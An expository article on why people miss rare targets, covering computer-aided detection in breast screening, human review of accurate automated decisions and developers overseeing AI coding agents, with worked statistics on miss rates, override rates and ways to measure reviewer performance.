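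Airports already use threat image projection, and some breast-screening programmes use double reading, but their use alone doesn't show how much these remedies reduce misses of rare targets. Airports are well placed to measure this. They could vary how often the projected images of weapons appear and which kinds of weapon they show, then compare how many weapons of other kinds screeners miss and how many harmless bags they stop.

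## Computer aids that mark suspicious places

Computer-aided detection marks places where a target might be. On a mammogram, the software usually draws a box around anything that resembles a cancer, and newer versions use artificial intelligence (AI) trained on past images. The radiologist must then judge the marked places and search the rest of the image for cancers the software did not mark. A correct mark should prevent some misses of rare targets, because it draws the searcher's attention to the target before they stop searching.

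### Why most marks are false

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and five of them have cancer. The software marks 90% of cancers, but it also marks 10% of healthy mammograms. On average it will mark four or five mammograms with cancer and about 100 without. Only four or five of the 104 marked mammograms therefore show cancer. If p is the prevalence, h the share of cancers marked and f the share of healthy images marked, then:

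share of marked images with cancer = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here, 4.3% of the mammograms that the software marks show cancer. If a developer tested the same software on a set in which half of the mammograms showed cancer, the share would be 90%.

A false-mark rate of 10% is realistic. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, pooled studies of AI software that scores how suspicious a mammogram looks. The software wrongly flagged about 11% of healthy mammograms at the strictest cut-off reported and 72% at the most lenient.

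The marks also lower the prevalence of cancer among the unmarked mammograms. About 896 of the 1,000 mammograms have no mark, and together they contain an average of 0.5 cancers, or about one per 1,800 mammograms. For a radiologist reading them, cancer is about nine times rarer than in screening without the software.

Experiments with radiologists don't always reproduce these conditions. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, two thirds of which showed a nodule or mass. They set the boxes to be right for 80% of the abnormal images and 80% of the normal ones, so nearly 90% of the marked images were abnormal.

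### How the marks should affect a decision

By Bayes' rule, a mark from the software in the example multiplies the odds of cancer by nine (90% divided by 10%), and the absence of a mark divides them by nine. Under the earlier formula for the best criterion, the radiologist should then shift c by ln 9 / d′, which is 1.1 in either direction if her d′ is 2. If her best criterion without the software was neutral, her results should change as follows.

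| Mammograms | Best c | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the software | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Marked | −1.1 | 2% | 54% |
| Unmarked | 1.1 | 54% | 2% |
| All, with the software | – | 7% | 7% |

The radiologist makes fewer than half as many errors of each kind, but misses more than half of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked. A radiologist who misses more unmarked cancers does not necessarily trust the software too much. The figures in the table are calculated as if her mistakes and the software's were unrelated, and the gain would be smaller if both missed the same faint tumours.

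### Correct marks, wrong marks and missing marks

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, measured how real searchers respond to computer marks. In one experiment, 24 untrained volunteers looked for a particular cancer that the researchers had added to real mammograms. In the low-prevalence condition, each volunteer searched 5,000 images, 100 of which contained the cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, appeared in the wrong place in 20 and was missing from the other 20. A box also appeared on 24% of the healthy images. The bottom row of the table shows the results for a separate group of 24 people who searched without boxes.

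| Red box | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| In the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Missing | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Never used | 0.7% | 10.2% |

At 2% prevalence, volunteers who saw the boxes missed about half as many of the correctly marked cancers as the group without boxes, but two and a half times as many of the unmarked ones. They missed about 11.5% of all 100 cancers, and the boxes brought no overall benefit. At these miss rates, software would have to mark at least 77% of cancers to be better than no software, assuming it never put a box in the wrong place on an image with cancer.

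Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to over-reliance on the boxes, but they could also be a low-prevalence effect. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box (about 0.5%) contained a cancer, compared with 6.4% of images with a box somewhere on them, whether or not the box marked the cancer. This could explain why volunteers missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box, since any box was a reason to look harder. Volunteers cleared healthy images in 0.67 seconds without a box and 0.75 seconds with one, while the group that never saw boxes took 0.93 seconds.

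The results were different when volunteers looked for eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign. Cancers appeared in 2% of the images and benign masses in another 2%. Volunteers without boxes missed 20% of the cancers. Another group, with boxes, missed about 10% overall. They missed 3% of the correctly marked cancers, 16% of the unmarked ones and 24% of those with a box in the wrong place.

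The boxes halved the miss rate, but false alarms rose from 13% to about 36% of healthy images. These volunteers seem to have been readier to say "target" in general, since they gave false alarms on 32% of even the healthy images without a box. The high rate may be specific to this group, because in a later experiment that used only 50% prevalence, false alarms were 11% with a box and 7% without.

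A misplaced box also made volunteers worse at classifying the cancers they found. They correctly called 72% of them cancerous when the box was in the right place, but only 60% when it was elsewhere.

Searches for letters give similar results. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found in 2012 that people looking for a T among Ls missed unmarked Ts more often than marked ones. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) found that marks impaired the detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare. *The message matters* reports that people can also rely too heavily on software that states whether the whole mammogram contains a cancer but doesn't mark a place.

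### When searchers dismiss correct marks

People who see many false marks may start to ignore the correct ones. In the first of the 2017 experiments with boxes, a box surrounded a cancer 58% of the time at 50% prevalence, but only 5% of the time at 2% prevalence. Volunteers missed almost none of the correctly marked cancers at 50% prevalence, but 5.6% of them at 2% prevalence. But each box covered more than a third of a typical image, so volunteers may have missed some of these cancers because they didn't search the whole box.

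*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) used much smaller boxes, which left little doubt about where to look. Twenty volunteers searched mammograms at 10% prevalence, and about one box in five was correct. In one condition, the boxes appeared with the mammogram. In the other, volunteers first answered without them, then saw the mammogram again with any boxes added and gave a final answer.

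Volunteers missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers when the boxes appeared immediately and 11% when they appeared later. Kunar suggests that people tend to stick to their first answer. The volunteers spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and about half a second on the second.

The delay still reduced misses overall, from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. Surprisingly, most of the improvement came from images in which the box was in the wrong place, and some of that benefit may not be real. Volunteers only had to say whether there was a cancer, so anyone who mistook the contents of a misplaced box for a cancer scored a hit without seeing the actual one.

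More accurate software could reverse the advantage of a delay. If it correctly marked 90 of 100 cancers, a rise of five percentage points in the miss rate for those 90 would mean four or five more missed. To compensate, volunteers would have to find at least that many more of the ten unmarked cancers.

In the United States, regulators require radiologists to look at the mammogram without marks first. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which Du-Crow and colleagues found that people searched less of the image on this first look than when no marks would follow. They seemed to rely on the marks to catch what they missed.

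Software can also wait to show its marks until the user asks for them. Drew and colleagues found that such an interactive aid did not make people miss more unmarked targets. But when Kunar let volunteers choose whether to see the boxes, they chose to see them on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, though their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Drew's volunteers earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to use the aid more.

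### Telling people how accurate the software is

More accurate marks should help, and a warning about their limits might prevent over-reliance. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested both ideas in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, with about 640 online volunteers. Each volunteer searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. One group had no aid. For the other groups, simulated AI correctly marked 4, 8 or 10 of the cancers and also marked 47 healthy mammograms.

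Misses fell as the marks became more accurate, but no group missed significantly fewer cancers than the group without an aid. Sensitivity (d′) was higher than in that group only when the software marked 10 of the 12 cancers.

Half of the volunteers with an aid learned its accuracy beforehand, for instance that it would highlight the cancer 83% of the time. Knowing this did not reduce misses, and it increased false alarms with the two less accurate versions. The volunteers may have taken "83%" to mean the chance that a box was correct, and so trusted the boxes far too much. Even the best version put only 10 of its 58 boxes (17%) around a cancer. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some volunteers the 17% figure instead.

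Other kinds of information may work better. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that strong warnings about the software's mistakes reduced over-reliance.

### Results from breast screening

Older marking software produced mostly disappointing results in clinics. US regulators approved it in the late 1990s, and its use came to cost an estimated $400 million a year. Several large studies found no benefit, and research cited by Kunar and colleagues found that clinicians missed more of the cancers the software had not marked. However, a randomised trial found that one reader with the software detected about as many cancers as two readers without it.

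Newer AI has performed better, partly because screening services use it both to mark suspicious places and to decide how many people should read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk scores and one read the rest. According to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, they did 44% fewer readings and recalled 2.1% of women, compared with 1.9% without it.

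In a 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet*, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The German PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed about 463,000 women in routine screening. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. The software labelled many mammograms as normal and issued an alert if a radiologist cleared a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. These alerts appeared for about 1.5% of the mammograms read with AI and led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. They came after the radiologist's first answer, like the delayed boxes in the laboratory, but were much less frequent.

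Screening can improve overall even if radiologists miss more of the cancers that AI leaves unmarked. In a hypothetical group of 100 women with cancer, radiologists working alone would miss 25 of the cancers. AI marks 90, and radiologists using it miss nine of those. They find three of the ten unmarked cancers, but would have found six without AI. Total misses still fall from 25 to 16.

The Swedish follow-up makes a large overall harm of this kind unlikely, but its total of cancers diagnosed between rounds could hide a smaller one. Some of those cancers grew after the screening, and radiologists may have dismissed others that the AI had marked. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare how often radiologists, with and without the software, find cancers that the AI does not mark. Comparing marked with unmarked cancers would exaggerate the harm, because a tumour that the AI misses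 is probably harder for people to see too.

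## People who check automated decisions that are nearly always right

A radiologist who uses marking software still reads the mammogram herself. In other jobs, a machine makes the decision and a person only checks it. A bank employee might check automated loan decisions, and a programmer might check changes an AI agent has made to a program. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) note that the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and that many see this oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

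If the system is nearly always right, its reviewers are looking for something rare. The research on visual search then suggests an argument:

1. The reviewer's job is to find wrong decisions, so a wrong decision is the target.
2. The prevalence of targets is therefore the system's error rate.
3. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.
4. Reviewers will therefore miss a larger share of the errors that a more accurate system makes.

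### How many errors get through

The conclusion is about the share of errors that reviewers miss, not the number. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 decisions and miss errors at the same rates as the volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed tools.

| System's error rate | Errors | Share missed | Errors that get through | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 840 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |

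The better system makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through falls only from 160 to 30. If reviewers had still missed 16% of errors, only 16 would have got through. The low-prevalence effect therefore removes only part of the benefit of a better system. Once the system's error rate is below 1.6%, fewer than 160 errors would get through even if nobody checked the decisions.

Review also becomes less productive as errors become rarer. At a 10% error rate, reviewers check about 12 decisions for every error they catch, and at 1% they check about 143. An employer may reasonably ask whether the same people could prevent more harm elsewhere.

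A rise in the miss rate after a system improves would not prove that rarity was to blame, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose a system makes 900 obvious errors, of which reviewers miss 10%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they miss 70%. They miss 160 of the 1,000 errors, or 16%. After an upgrade, the system makes only 67 obvious errors and 33 subtle ones. Reviewers who are just as good as before at spotting each kind will now miss about 30% of the total. An organisation that compares its reviewers' results before and after an upgrade can't separate this effect from the effect of rarity. Search experiments avoid the problem by using the same kinds of target at every prevalence.

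### When a wrong decision is the target

Checking automated decisions is most like searching for rare targets when the reviewer sees the system's decision and has to say whether it is right. The correct answer is then almost always "right", just as it is almost always "no target" for a baggage screener.

Reviewers could instead make their own decision before seeing the system's. If about half of loan applicants deserve a loan, neither answer is rare, however accurate the system is. Suppose a reviewer who works this way is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, she would disagree with 90 of those and miss ten. But she would also disagree with 990 correct decisions. Someone would have to settle all 1,080 disagreements, and the system would be wrong in only one in twelve. This approach also helps less when the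 underlying condition is rare, as cancer is in screening. Deciding first may also make reviewers less likely to simply agree with the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own.

The error rate that reviewers encounter may also differ from the system's overall error rate. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and sends only its 500 least certain decisions for review, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewers then face a 10% error rate and, by the 2005 figures, miss eight of the 50 errors. The other 50 errors are never reviewed, so 58 remain in total, compared with 30 if reviewers checked all 10,000 decisions, which would take 20 times as much work.

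### Case files, feedback and costs

Findings about guidance and eye movements may not carry over from pictures of overlapping tools to documents such as loan files. A volunteer searching for a hammer knows roughly what it looks like, while an error in a file might be a date that contradicts another page or an allergy that nobody wrote down. Findings about judgement are more likely to carry over, because rarity also increased misses when people compared two faces or classified single blood cells with feedback, tasks that involve little searching.

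Reviewers, like baggage screeners, often get no feedback. This may weaken the low-prevalence effect, but reviewers can still learn that errors are rare from long experience or from the developer's accuracy figures.

Costs may matter more than either of these differences. Volunteers in search experiments usually lose little by looking for another second, but a careful check of a document can take many minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who chooses how long to spend on each draft. A draft contains an error with probability q, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having missed it is e^(−V/κ). An error that gets through costs c minutes to deal with later, while one that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. The total cost is lowest when one more minute of checking would save exactly one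 minute elsewhere, which happens when:

share of errors missed = q† / q, where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking is not worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%.

| System's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Share missed | Errors that get through, per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% | 85 |
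| 1% | 50 seconds | 85% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 50 |

In this model, making the system ten times more accurate saves much checking time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through. The share of errors missed rises much more steeply than in the 2005 experiment, even though the reviewer behaves sensibly and has no bias. Real reviewers cannot tune their effort this finely, and the result depends on the assumption that each extra minute finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. But the model shows why an organisation needs to know how much harm a missed error does and who suffers it. If c were 6,000 minutes, the best reviewer would let through only about eight errors per 10,000 drafts at either a 10% or a 1% error rate, but a reviewer who never faces the consequences has little reason to check that carefully.

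### Trust in the machine

People may also check less because they trust the machine. Researchers call this automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on both and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

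The low-prevalence effect can occur without a trusted machine or a competing task. The 2005 volunteers had only one thing to do, and nobody had searched the pictures before them. In ordinary review work, however, it is hard to tell whether reviewers miss errors because they trust the system or because errors are rare, since reviewers also come to trust a system that seldom makes errors. Warning them about the system's weaknesses or relieving them of other duties might help if the cause is trust, but if the cause is rarity, they may keep missing errors even when they distrust the system and read every page.

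An experiment could separate complacency from a prevalence effect by varying the true error rate and the reviewers' trust independently. Researchers would plant the same errors in the same case files, but wrong decisions would make up 2% of the files for some reviewers and 20% for others. Within each group, the researchers would tell some reviewers that the decisions came from a highly reliable system and others that they came from trainees. Software would record which documents each reviewer opened. Complacency should lead reviewers who trust the source to open fewer documents and miss more errors at the same true error rate, especially if they also have another task. A prevalence effect should make reviewers miss a larger share of errors at 2% than at 20%, whoever they think made the decisions, including errors in documents they opened.

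Reviewers who see few errors would gradually come to trust the trainees too, so the researchers would have to ask about trust during the experiment or compare reviewers before they had much experience of the source. The researchers could also give each reviewer decisions from a reliable system and an unreliable one in the same session. Overall prevalence would then be the same for both, and only trust in the source would differ.

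Lijo has run part of such an experiment, but on AI reviewers. An AI model checked short financial briefs that another model had drafted, and could look up any of the nine figures behind each brief. Thirty per cent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it missed no errors. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors because the false rate led it to check less. Lijo stresses that the test is not direct evidence about people. It also could not detect a low-prevalence effect in AI reviewers, because the sets of drafts with the lowest error rates contained at most one error.

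### Studies that varied how often errors occurred

An experiment with emails provides the clearest evidence that rarity matters outside visual search. In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), volunteers did simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails, some of which were cyberattacks. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* explains that attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails in the three groups. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. They also point out that an attacker could exploit this.

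The volunteers judged the emails themselves, not a machine's verdict on each one, so trust in a machine is a less likely explanation than in most studies of automation. However, each person in the 1% group received only about three attacks. Sawyer and Hancock also report that accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, as in the Airport Scanner game, but three levels of prevalence are too few to establish its shape.

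People who label examples for AI developers show the effect too. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), miss rates fell and false alarms rose as prevalence increased. Combining several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of error, but it did not reduce misses in one experiment at 10% prevalence, where individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three people each miss 60% of targets independently and the majority decides, together they miss about 65%. A group of reviewers who vote could therefore catch fewer errors than a single reviewer would. Letting any one reviewer send a decision back would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

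The results are less clear when people monitor a machine. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch three automated displays at once. The displays were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. People detected failures about equally well on all three, which seems to contradict the argument from search. They detected fewer failures when they had more to do.

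Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among the displays. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the three displays as one system. If so, they may also have learned a single average error rate, about 17% if each display made the same number of decisions. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people automatically check each source according to its own reliability. Everyone saw the same three displays, so the experiment cannot show what happens when everything a person monitors becomes more reliable.

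In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's overall quality between people. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone, for which he had objective test results. Some had no AI, and the others received recommendations from a perfect, a good or a less accurate AI. The recruiters knew which type they had. Those with higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on the applications and assessed them less accurately than those with lower-quality AI.

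Dell'Acqua's model is similar to Lijo's. A recruiter checks an application only if the chance of being wrong without checking outweighs the effort. Suppose a check always gives the right answer, and the recruiter minds the effort as much as a 10% chance of a mistake. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. If it is right 92% of the time, the recruiter checks nothing and is wrong 8% of the time. The more accurate AI leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter is better off.

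The experiment shows that a more accurate system can lead people to check less, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because recruiters with the better AI saw fewer wrong recommendations and had also been told beforehand that it was better. Each recruiter reviewed only 44 applications, too few to learn much about the error rate from experience, so what Dell'Acqua told them probably mattered more.

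### Studies with one error rate

Other studies show that people miss many of a machine's errors, but these studies don't compare rare errors with common ones. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Sibley, Devlin and colleagues had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed twice, once by missing a target and once by raising a false alarm. The miss was noticed by 34% of the people and the false alarm by 67%. In the earlier experiment with three displays, people also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives people something specific to check, but to notice a miss they have to search for the target themselves.

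People who overlooked the failures came to trust the automation more, and those who noticed them came to trust it less. This could make the problem worse over time. A missed error looks to the reviewer like another correct decision, so a reviewer who starts out careless would see less and less reason to check.

In a 2025 study described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained an error, so errors were not especially rare, but the physicians failed on average to correct two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician dealt with all four. Ninety per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the physicians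 caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

The error rate was 22% for everyone, so the study cannot show whether rarity makes physicians miss more errors. The physicians' miss rate was more than twice that of the 2005 volunteers at 50% or 10% prevalence, which suggests that trust, lack of time or task difficulty can cause many misses without rarity. Some physicians may also have noticed an error but decided it wasn't worth correcting, which would count as a miss because the researchers judged them by their edits.

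Reviewers can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% that were three points off and 55% that were four points off, but they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards.

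### Developers who oversee software agents

Programmers now supervise AI agents that write code and take actions such as editing files. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' company. Besides reviewing the finished code, the developers restricted beforehand what the agent could do, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. They found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

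If tests catch most of the errors, the ones left for the human reviewer are rarer and of a kind that the tests do not catch. A developer who relies on the tests will therefore not find them.

Developers also have to approve individual actions. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee it. People could become careless about approvals because errors are rare, because there are too many requests, or because the requests are hard to understand.

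People can approve more of an agent's actions automatically without overseeing it less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, more often let it act without asking than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped answering routine requests and started watching for signs of trouble. None of this research on developers varied how often the agents made errors, so it doesn't test whether rarer errors are easier to miss.

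### Why the override rate says so little

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers overturn a system's decisions. This override rate combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = q × h + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the system's error rate, h is the share of errors reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct decisions they overturn. Very different situations can produce the same overturn rate. In each row of the table, reviewers have overturned 100 of 10,000 decisions.

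| Errors made by the system | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 905 |
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

An override rate of 1% can therefore result from excellent review of a good system, very poor review of a bad one, or mostly mistaken overrides of a nearly perfect one. Examining the overturned decisions would identify the last case, shown in the bottom row. It would not distinguish the top two rows, because they differ only in the decisions that reviewers approved.

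Changes in approval rates are just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, the share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become used to approving, as the title suggests, but they may also have learned to recognise good code, or the agents' code may have improved. Reviews took longer as approvals rose, which does not look like simple carelessness, although the paper notes that the code may just have waited longer in a queue. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much of the approved code was faulty.

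### What to measure instead

To find out how many errors get through, an organisation has to recheck some of the approved decisions. Independent experts could thoroughly examine a random sample without knowing what the first reviewer had decided. In the middle row of the table, about 9% of the approved decisions are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about 27 errors. In the top row, only about one approved decision in 2,000 is wrong, so the sample would probably contain none. If experts find no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. Lijo applies the same rule to deciding when people can stop checking. In his example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, so someone would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error before stopping.

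A random sample is a slow way to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, because it contains so few errors. Planted errors, which work like the probe trials used in search, are faster because the organisation knows how many there are, but they also raise prevalence. If a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and a manager plants another 100, prevalence doubles and reviewers may catch a larger share than they normally would. A special test in which half of the decisions are wrong would be even less realistic. The manager should therefore plant errors sparingly, spread them over months and combine the results of many reviewers. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, but if they catch 70 of 100, it is probably between 60% and 79%.

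Planted errors should also resemble the real ones. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a test with only large errors would have overstated their ability to find small ones. An average can hide a type of error that hardly anyone catches, so organisations should report results separately for each important type, such as wrong figures, missing facts, unfair refusals and actions the agent had no permission to take. Rare but serious types need their own planted examples, because reviewers may become good at finding the common types while overlooking the rest.

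The share of correct decisions that reviewers reject matters as much as the share of errors they catch. If reviewers performed like the experts in *EduPanel* and overturned every decision they disagreed with, at a 1% error rate they would overturn about 990 correct decisions to catch 44 wrong ones. With both rates, an organisation can calculate d′ and c to see whether reviewers have become less able to recognise errors or just less willing to object. Records of which documents reviewers opened would help show whether they missed an error because they never looked at the evidence.

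Reviewers also need the time and authority to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are and how well their interventions work. For planted errors, this means recording both whether the reviewer noticed the error and whether the wrong decision would have been stopped in time.
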